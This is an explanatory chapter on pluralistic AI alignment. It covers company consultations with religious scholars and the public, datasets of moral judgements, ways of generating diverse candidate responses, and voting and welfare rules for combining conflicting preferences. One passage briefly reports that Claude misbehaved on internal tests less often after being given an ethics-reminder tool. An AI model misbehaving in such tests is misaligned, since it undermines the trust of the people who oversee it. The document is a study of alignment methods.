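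### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose its own advisers. Its May 2026 post *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with clergy, philosophers and other scholars from over 15 religious and cross-cultural communities. The company hoped the talks might inform the behaviours it tests, the values it trains Claude to have, and Claude's constitution. A constitution is a written set of principles used to train a model or judge its responses. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked members of the American public to help draft one, but this time it consulted people with specialist knowledge.

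Anthropic invited religious thinkers partly through personal contacts. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Greg Cootsona, who runs the organisation AI and Faith, received an email, and that Anthropic found Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, through a friend of a friend after asking for names. About 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March 2026. The early participants were Christian, but a late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Using personal contacts is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, though it favours people academics and technologists already know.

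Most of the discussion took place in private. A September New York Times story, *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (Dias, 2026), drew on interviews with 20 religious and philosophical thinkers and with Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the effort. Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering the company's unpublished research, and Anthropic wanted key parts of many conversations kept confidential.

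A company has ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research, but these confidentiality agreements matter more when a participant speaks for a community, because its members can't fully check what their representative heard or agreed to. Dias reports that the meetings were also meant to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. On that subject, the company was persuading its advisers as well as listening to them. Many participants arrived sceptical and left ready to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were converted.

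Several participants thought well of the process. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads an initiative on ethics and AI at the University of Notre Dame, told Fauria that Anthropic engaged with religion more rigorously than other technology companies she had talked to. At her meeting, staff explained the models in plain terms. The participants, who came from several Christian denominations, then asked questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot.

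Green rejected the suggestion that the company was "ethics washing", or using religion's moral seriousness to improve its image. He told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly have spotted a pretence. But he also remembered some awkward sessions and uncertainty about what anyone would do with the information. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, questions whether it is worth trying to work out executives' intentions, and suggests judging what companies do and what their business model rewards. Her standard is more useful here because a company can listen sincerely and still ignore the advice.

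Anthropic has published one concrete result, which followed a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Participants kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, and it misbehaved markedly less often on several of the company's internal tests. Anthropic hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing.

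This experiment is about how reliably a model acts on its values, not which values it should have, so it wouldn't move Claude toward A, B or C on the care-home question. In its post, Anthropic expresses hopes about the content of Claude's values but doesn't identify any passage of the constitution that the talks changed or any training examples that came from them.

### Turning a religion into principles

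Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the assumption that developers can extract a set of moral principles from any religion. He told Fauria that people commonly think of religion as a rule book, and that this view fits scriptural religions, in practice the Abrahamic ones. Developers who rely on this view risk prioritizing those traditions and distorting faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

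The care-home case shows how this could happen. In one household, duty to parents might consist of shared meals, daily prayers at a family altar and a known place for the grandmother at festivals, without anyone ever having needed a rule. If a developer asks a representative of this tradition for its principle, the reply may be something like "honour your parents". That is easy to put in a document, but it sounds like the Ten Commandments and leaves out most of what the family would lose if the grandmother moved into a care home.

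Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that when a developer combines the traditions, an AI system may mix them until none is recognisable, or until the mixture favours Western religions. He accepts that living traditions learn from one another, but gradually and on their own terms.

Anthropic partly answers Keane's objection by saying that it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and wants to know how good character forms. Green, too, understood the goal as a disposition toward good behaviour, not a list of prohibitions. But Anthropic also hopes to use the talks to revise a written constitution, and the objection applies whenever someone turns a practice into a sentence. Developers could reduce the damage by collecting cases and stories alongside principles, and by asking members of each tradition whether they recognise themselves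 in the result.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI consulted a much larger and less specialised group. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on questions covered by the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and did not read the document itself. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI had generated three to cover different realistic opinions about how to answer, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices, in their native language if they preferred. They also scored and wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. OpenAI later used these rubrics for a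 dataset called CoVal.

The sample was varied but didn't match the world's population. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. That left an average of about 37 participants for each of the other 18 countries. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random, the margin of error for a country with 37 participants would have been about 16 percentage points. The survey could therefore show broad patterns but not what people in individual countries, such as Kenya or Chile, think.

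OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may not come from the document's text. An average can also hide a group that mostly disagrees. If four-fifths of participants agreed 90% of the time and the rest only 40%, the average would still be 80%.

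OpenAI then looked for changes that would close the gaps. In one approach, a model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with participants. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response once many more people take part.

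The company kept the final say. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They considered safety policy, changes already under way and risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as the risk that a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. The reviewers were less likely to adopt proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

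Some of these reasons are good. Someone who ranks four responses to one prompt isn't asked what would happen if millions of people received similar responses. But OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in the new wording or accepted the reasons for a rejection. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, so the exercise is more useful for correcting a common default than for handling a conflict like the one between Group 1 and Group 2.

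The route from this survey to training is clearer than Anthropic's, but it still has gaps. OpenAI released the participants' data and promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI trains models toward the Spec and tests them against it, and that many changes to the Spec have come from public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. It also acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Neither company's account traces a participant's judgement through to a change in a trained model's answers.

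### When one person or one label stands for a divided group

A spokesperson can describe a group accurately and still mislead the developer. Suppose five congregations of equal size each send one person to report their majority view. In three congregations, 60% of the members choose Response C, and in the other two only 10% do. Three of the five spokespeople will report C, although only 40% of all the members chose it. The reports leave out the minority views in each congregation before anyone applies an aggregation rule.

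Spokespeople often differ from members in other ways too. Clergy and scholars have usually spent years studying their tradition's official teaching, which ordinary members may follow loosely or reject on particular points. A priest can explain what the church teaches about duty to parents, but a parishioner who has nursed her father for six years may know more about what that duty demands. Two parishioners with that experience may also have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

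Demographic labels cause a related problem. Researchers often find low agreement within demographic groups, so a label can be a poor guide to any one member's view. If 55% of people over 60 choose C, compared with 45% of younger people, the age groups differ, but a developer who treats C as the older group's view will be wrong about 45% of the older group. People also belong to several groups at once. A developer could count a young Catholic care worker as young, as Catholic or as a care worker, and that choice may change which view she appears to support.

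Outsiders drew some of the boundaries between religious groups. Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, told Fauria that people who practised what are now called Buddhism and Hinduism didn't see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A developer who reserves one seat for "Hinduism" relies on a category that many communities now share but didn't originally define.

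A developer can avoid some of this by recruiting several members of each group who disagree with one another, asking each spokesperson how views divide within the group, and recording individual judgements before assigning any label. It can also let ordinary members challenge their spokesperson's account. This takes more work than inviting one scholar from each of 15 traditions, but the developer would at least know whether it had heard a consensus or one side of an argument.

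### Who has the right to choose

Better recruitment doesn't explain why the developer was entitled to run the process. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling take up this question in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), where they criticise two common targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, as the care-home adviser affects both the user and the parent. More importantly, neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects.

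Gabriel and Keeling propose that developers align AI with principles that fair processes produce. Like the negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, these principles can differ from one setting to another. On this view, if someone in Group 2 dislikes an answer, the developer should be able to point to a process that treated their claim fairly, not just to the fact that most users liked the answer.

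A fair process needs rules about who takes part, and somebody has to choose those rules before it begins. If they must also be chosen by a fair process, that process needs its own rules, and so on. Gabriel recognised the danger of this regress in his 2020 paper. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he answered that no perfect system exists and that designing a good one is an art. That seems right, but it leaves a company a lot of freedom to call its own design fair.

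*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates first-order choices, about how to define and measure values, from second-order choices, about who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones and through what process. Suppose a developer defines "respect for parents" by asking 1,000 online raters to compare pairs of responses. The definition, the raters and the comparisons are first-order choices. Whether the developer had the authority to make those choices alone is a second-order question, which recruiting more raters wouldn't answer.

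Researchers often don't explain how they chose the groups or the people who speak for them. In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh says the choices in many projects are somewhat random and rest on unstated assumptions about what is legitimate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) set out to classify the values in highly cited alignment papers, but so few of them defined or engaged with human values that it had to add the more basic question of whether each paper did so at all.

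Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial diversity hides the fact that a system still follows one set of values. She suggests "value cards", based on the two levels of choice, which would let outsiders track how pluralistic a system is. The two companies are similar at the second level. OpenAI surveyed the public and Anthropic invited scholars, but each company chose the participants, the questions and what to do with the answers.

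Schuster and Kilov doubt that broader participation would be enough to make this acceptable. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a constitution all fail to give a model's answers adequate justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. They would put less effort into involving people in training and more into holding AI accountable to those it affects. They compare developers with public health officials and car designers, whom nobody elects but whose decisions people generally have reason to accept. These officials and designers answer indirectly to democratic institutions and can give reasons that others can contest.

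Accountability of this kind would help people who were never surveyed. A woman who believed that the adviser had pushed her son toward a care home could ask for the reasons and appeal to someone outside the company. But such accountability requires an outside body with the power to demand changes, and a company can't create one by consulting more people. Before recruiting anyone, a developer can publish which decisions the participants will make, which it will keep for itself, and what would justify overruling the participants.

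## Collecting moral judgements from each group

After a developer recruits members of Group 1 and Group 2, whoever designs the rating task decides which questions raters see, which responses they judge, how they record their judgements and how many people answer each question. A poor choice on any of these can remove a group's view from the data before anyone applies an aggregation rule.

### Which questions to ask

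Raters reveal more when they judge responses to a particular request than when they answer a general survey question. If a survey asked whether children should help their elderly parents, most people in both groups might say yes, and the developer would learn little about what the model should tell the user.

Raters can write their own prompts or judge responses to prompts the developer has prepared. For PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, 1,500 people gave feedback on conversations they had started themselves, often about topics on which values differ. The dataset links this feedback to each person's profile. It shows what people want to discuss, but because only one person judged the responses to each prompt, it doesn't show how members of other groups would have judged them.

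Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) combined both approaches in Community Alignment, a larger dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Raters judged responses to prepared prompts, then started conversations about something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But the researchers had a model draft the prepared prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and human rights. The prompts best suited to comparing raters therefore leave out many of the sharpest moral disputes.

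OpenAI sought out topics that people disagree on for CoVal, the dataset from its 2025 survey. In one of the artificial prompts described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay.

The instructions can also affect whether raters report their preferences or their moral judgements. Community Alignment told raters to rely only on their own opinions and preferences, which is sensible for learning what people like. But someone in Group 2 might want to receive Response C herself and still think an assistant shouldn't say it to strangers. A developer who needs her moral judgement about the assistant should ask for it separately.

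### When no response expresses a group's view

Zhang and colleagues compared the responses people prefer with the responses models write to find out how often candidate responses leave out views that raters hold.

About 200 people in each of five countries first judged sample responses and wrote their own. Their preferences separated especially well along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, authority and ties between parents and children, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and participation.

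The polling company YouGov then recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to a mother, and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary output of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. On the secular-rational dimension, for example, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. A person's score was the average over their choices.

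The researchers also had 21 language models write responses to the same requests. GPT-4o judged where each response fell relative to the balanced one. On responses that people had already labelled, its judgements matched the labels 80–91% of the time.

People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the five countries were similar to one another, perhaps because the requests were so ordinary. The models varied far less. In English, nearly all of them wrote responses that expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the models' region. In Hindi, some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

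The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama response, so it doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy. People chose that response 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four responses. That is a fair reason, but many people evidently liked the ordinary response, whether for its values or its style. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but still varied widely.

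This lack of variety is a serious problem for preference data. Developers commonly produce candidates by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across models, only 15% of four-candidate sets produced this way included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival response. More randomness didn't reliably help, since a model can vary its words without varying the values it expresses. If all four candidates are versions of Response A, everyone in Group 2 has to choose one of them, and the dataset shows agreement that doesn't exist.

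### Generating candidates that differ on purpose

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. For Community Alignment, it worked as follows:

1. Give one model the user's request and ask for several responses at once that represent diverse values.
2. Tell it to make each response complete in itself, without an opening that announces whose perspective it takes.
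3. Separate the output into candidates. In the first round of a conversation, use three of these and add the model's ordinary response as the fourth.
4. Ask the rater to choose one. For 44% of comparisons, raters also explained their choice.

The model writes each candidate response after seeing the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. When GPT-4o responded four separate times to a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, it produced four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" When it wrote all four responses together, one suggested talking through the unfinished task and another defended slowing down. Across models, writing the responses together raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

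The researchers then tested whether the added variety helped models learn. They took PRISM's prompts, produced candidates in three ways and had GPT-4o choose the candidate that best expressed a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original did. A result of 50% means that training made no difference. With DPO and the smaller Llama model, the results were:

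| Value to learn | One model, separate responses | 21 models, separate responses | One model, responses that differ on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Deliberately varied candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model tested. Using 21 models instead of one helped much less, because the models tend to respond in similar ways.

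GPT-4o both chose the training responses and graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn something from varied candidate responses, but not that people with traditional values would approve of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also note that they tested only two value dimensions.

Another risk is that the model's output determines what "diverse values" means. For the care-home question, the model might present Group 2's view as a harsh sermon, and members who agree with C might choose B just to avoid the tone. Developers could let raters write the response they find missing, as the first small study did, and show the most common additions to later raters.

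### Who is missing from the larger dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of them aren't in English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. The median Community Alignment rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what an individual consistently prefers.

To catch careless raters, the researchers included tests in which only one response was relevant to the request. They also had auditors read a sample of the written explanations, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these checks.

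These checks did not help people who never reached them. Even raters judging responses in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance them by education. A developer studying duties to elderly parents should worry about losing older people and those with less schooling, because their views on the care home may well differ from those of the remaining raters.

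### Comparisons, ratings, reasons and criteria

Unlike comparisons, ratings record how strong a preference is, and they can measure different qualities separately. In *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, Ali, Kocak and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and emotional awareness. Written reasons help explain a choice, but someone has to interpret thousands of them.

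CoVal asked for criteria, which are easier to compare than free-form reasons. For each prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also add their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated.

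Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear, too subjective or self-contradictory, such as one that required the model to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. This fuller version, CoVal-full, still includes criteria that conflict with one another.

A shorter version, CoVal-core, has up to four criteria per prompt. To make it, the researchers used language models and human review to rewrite every criterion as something the model should do, merge duplicates and select the highest-rated compatible criteria. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. Neither appears in the core version, where the criteria are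 instead a neutral tone, cited facts, discussion of the effects on gender equality and simple analogies.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views of their participants. A clear example is the prompt about a family's beliefs on being gay, where one core criterion requires the model not to express personal opinions and another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would defend the second criterion, but it favors one side of the question that divides the groups and is hard to reconcile with the first.

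To score a response with the full version, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it satisfies:

contribution = (average rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Suppose 16 people give "ask what the parent wants" an average rating of 6. It contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If one person writes "remind the user what children owe their parents" and rates it 10, it contributes 10. This lets an unusual view influence the score, but it also lets one enthusiastic participant nearly match 16 others.

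Averaging can also hide a conflict completely. Suppose six people in Group 1 rate "tell the user that the move is wrong" at −6, and four in Group 2 rate it at +9. The average is zero, the same as for a criterion nobody cares about. Developers should look at how each group's ratings are spread before averaging them.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore captured part of what people wanted, but predicted the group's combined ranking better than individual preferences.

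### When one rater is torn between values

A rater who believes in both duty to parents and individual choice may not know whether A or C is better. If the task makes him choose, the dataset won't distinguish his answer from that of someone who has no doubts.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate this kind of conflict from indifference. In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights. Let s₁ be the weighted support that these priorities give the first option, and s₂ the support they give the second. Two quantities describe the person's state:

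r = s₁ + s₂ (how much is at stake)

k = s₁ − s₂ (how clearly one side wins)

The person is indifferent if r falls below a threshold t₁. They are in conflict if r reaches that threshold but the size of k is less than t₂ × r. The table sets both thresholds at 0.25, with invented levels of support:

| Choice | s₁ | s₂ | r | k | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C, for a rater torn between duty and choice | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.10 | Conflict |
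| A or C, for a convinced member of Group 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Prefers A |
| Two versions of B with different greetings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Indifference |

The usual Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it predicts almost the same probability, close to 50%, for the first and last rows. This misses that the rater in the first row cares a great deal about the answer and the one in the last row would accept either.

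Such conflict seems common in hard moral choices. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

The researchers then simulated people who answered arbitrarily when torn, for instance by flipping a coin or favouring whoever resembled them. A system trained on these forced answers misjudged the weights of people's priorities by 14–24% of the maximum possible error. Its typical decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available value, but its worst lost 17–39%. Forced choices may therefore be tolerable for everyday requests but much riskier for rare, serious ones.

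Letting the simulated people say "undecided" made the estimated weights much more accurate. With moderate levels of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs to 2. It was 0.16 when people were forced to choose, even assuming they resolved their indecision exactly as the system expected, and 0.34 when the system discarded undecided answers. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference added almost nothing, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough. But real raters might press it to save effort, and the simulations covered simple choices among candidates with five known features, not long written responses.

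A more basic problem is that some values concern a whole pattern of answers. Suppose a rater wants the model to hold sons and daughters to the same duty. If she sees only a daughter's question, she can't tell which response serves that value, because the right choice depends on how the model answers sons. Flanigan and Si prove that when a value favours each option equally often and equally strongly, depending on what happens in other cases, it has no effect on the pattern of choices, so even unlimited comparisons of single cases can't reveal it. In one of their examples, a person who cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about family looks like someone who cares only about family.

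They suggest asking people directly about such priorities. A developer could also show them the responses to the son and the daughter side by side and ask whether the pair is acceptable.

### How many raters each group needs

The number depends on the smallest difference between groups that the developer wants to detect. With n randomly chosen raters in each of two groups, and opinion near an even split, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is roughly

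1.96 × √(0.5/n)

With ten raters per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 44 percentage points. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would choose answer A, a sample that small will usually miss the difference. Reducing the margin to 20 points takes about 48 raters per group, and an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference takes about 100.

Collecting judgements on a thousand prompts from 100 raters in each of two groups would require 200,000 judgements, nearly as many as in all of Community Alignment. CoVal averaged about 17 participants per prompt, too few to compare groups on a single prompt. A practical compromise is to have many raters judge a small set of important prompts and a few raters judge the rest. Developers can also pool related prompts to estimate a group's general tendency, though a group may favour duty in one family situation and choice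 in another.

### Splitting a limited budget between groups

Developers can get more from a limited budget by having an AI model predict most people's choices from their profiles and paying for human judgements only where they help most. The predictions will be less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which people to pay for their own answers.

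They first measure how accurately the data represents each person i. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that someone prefers A, and she does. The error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Buying her real answer reduces it to zero. U_i is 1 minus her average error over all the comparisons, so a higher value means better representation. The method then chooses which answers to buy so as to maximise

J = Σ_i w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

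The weight w_i lets the developer prioritize a chosen group, and ρ controls how much extra attention goes to people whom the data represents poorly. At ρ = 1, the same improvement counts equally for everyone with the same weight. At ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with U = 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with U = 0.9.

The developer can't know the error on an answer before buying it, so three other AI models estimate it. The developer repeatedly buys the answer with the largest estimated gain in J and updates U for the person who gave it. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing answers one at a time in this way gives the best possible total for the estimated objective.

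They tested the method on collections of invented people with artificial preferences, revealing a stored answer whenever the method "bought" one. The target group was a random 10% of these people. For the African collection, with real answers for 20% of comparisons, average representation (U × 100) was:

| How answers were chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
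| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New method, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, double weight for target group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

In this collection, favouring the target group disadvantaged everyone else only slightly. The disadvantage was greater when the researchers doubled the group's weight but left ρ at 1, because more than a third of the budget then went to a tenth of the people. Setting ρ to −5 limits this, since each further answer from a well-represented person counts for less.

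The researchers also trained models on the resulting data with DPO. In the version that favoured the target group, collecting 20% of the answers gave 75–86% of the average improvement from collecting them all. Choosing informative answers mattered much more than deciding whom to favour, since in the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, the trained models' accuracy changed by at most 0.13 percentage points on any measure.

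With real groups, the method can fail in a way that tests on artificial groups may not reveal. If all the AI models are wrong about Group 2 in the same way, their predictions will agree and the estimated error will be small. Suppose each model gives only a 5% chance that a particular member prefers C to A. The estimated error is about 0.05, so the method will probably choose other questions to ask. If she does prefer C, the true error is about 0.90. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models were similar to one another, which makes such shared mistakes plausible. Developers could guard against them by choosing some of each group's questions at random, whatever the models predict.

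## Combining incompatible judgements by a voting or welfare rule

Suppose the developer of the care-home model now has full rankings from both groups. Everyone in Group 1 (60% of the people) ranks the responses A, B, C, and everyone in Group 2 (the other 40%) ranks them B, C, A. If the model needs one default answer, the developer has to apply an aggregation rule, and some reasonable rules give A while others give B.

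Majority comparison takes the responses two at a time. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. The Borda count, which carries the name of an eighteenth-century Frenchman, gives a response two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. The average points per person are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

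Under the Borda rule, a response can win because nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda rewards broad acceptability. The classic complaint is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons already use something close to Borda, usually without having chosen it. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

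P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores. When the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This approach suits raters who share one set of scores and sometimes make mistakes, but it treats moral disagreement as error too.

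Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses as a Borda count would, by their average win rate. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

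In the care-home case, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each response any score. If some responses come up more often than others, wins against them count for more, so whoever chooses the candidate responses can change the outcome. If raters never see C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random from a pool, B scores higher than A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. C may well be rarer than that, since models seldom write traditional responses unless asked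 for variety.

Paraphrases cause the same problem. Ten rewordings of A add no new moral position, but they shrink C's share of the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. The developer then has to decide which responses count as similar.

Many developers also reduce several raters' choices on a pair to one majority label before training. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins, which reverses the result obtained without this step.

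Fine-tuning can then turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard method, the ideal trained model's probability for each response is the original probability times e^(t × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The developer sets t, which controls how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model writes A twice as often as B, and t is 5, the trained model writes B about 70% of the time.

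### Using strength of preference, or chance

Rankings don't show how much each group cares. Suppose the developer could measure how good each response is for a member of each group, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Population average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0 |

Mean welfare, which maximises the average, picks A. The max-min rule, which helps the worst-off group as much as possible, picks B. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities and so penalises very low ones, also picks B.

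A proportional lottery picks a person at random and uses that person's favourite response, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. Group 2 gets a share that matches its size. But each user's advice depends on luck, and average welfare falls to about 0.62, slightly below what everyone would get from A.

None of these rules selects C, because everyone prefers B to C. The developer therefore only has to decide between A and B, even if the two groups' first choices look far apart.

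### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

1. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
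3. No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Borda breaks the second condition. If Group 1 moved C above B, B's points would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Majority comparison meets the second condition but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third group ranked the responses C, A, B, and all three groups were the same size. Two-thirds of people would prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

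Despite the theorem, majority comparison can produce a consistent ranking when people disagree. With the original two groups, it ranks the responses A, B, C. Majority preferences can't form a cycle if the responses lie on a line, such as from free choice to duty, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Both care-home groups fit that pattern.

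Arrow's proof also covers only rules that work from rankings alone. Mean welfare and max-min fall outside it because they compare strengths of preference between people, which needs separate justification. A lottery produces probabilities instead of a ranking, and a model that presents both views or serves each group separately needs no group ranking. Even with more raters or a larger model, the developer can't have a rule that uses only rankings, accepts any rankings people submit and meets all three conditions.

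### When a reward model overrules everyone

Borda meets Arrow's first condition, but a real reward model may not. It calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't raise one response's score without affecting others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They checked it against two axioms, meaning conditions that a good rule should satisfy:

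- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it must rank higher.
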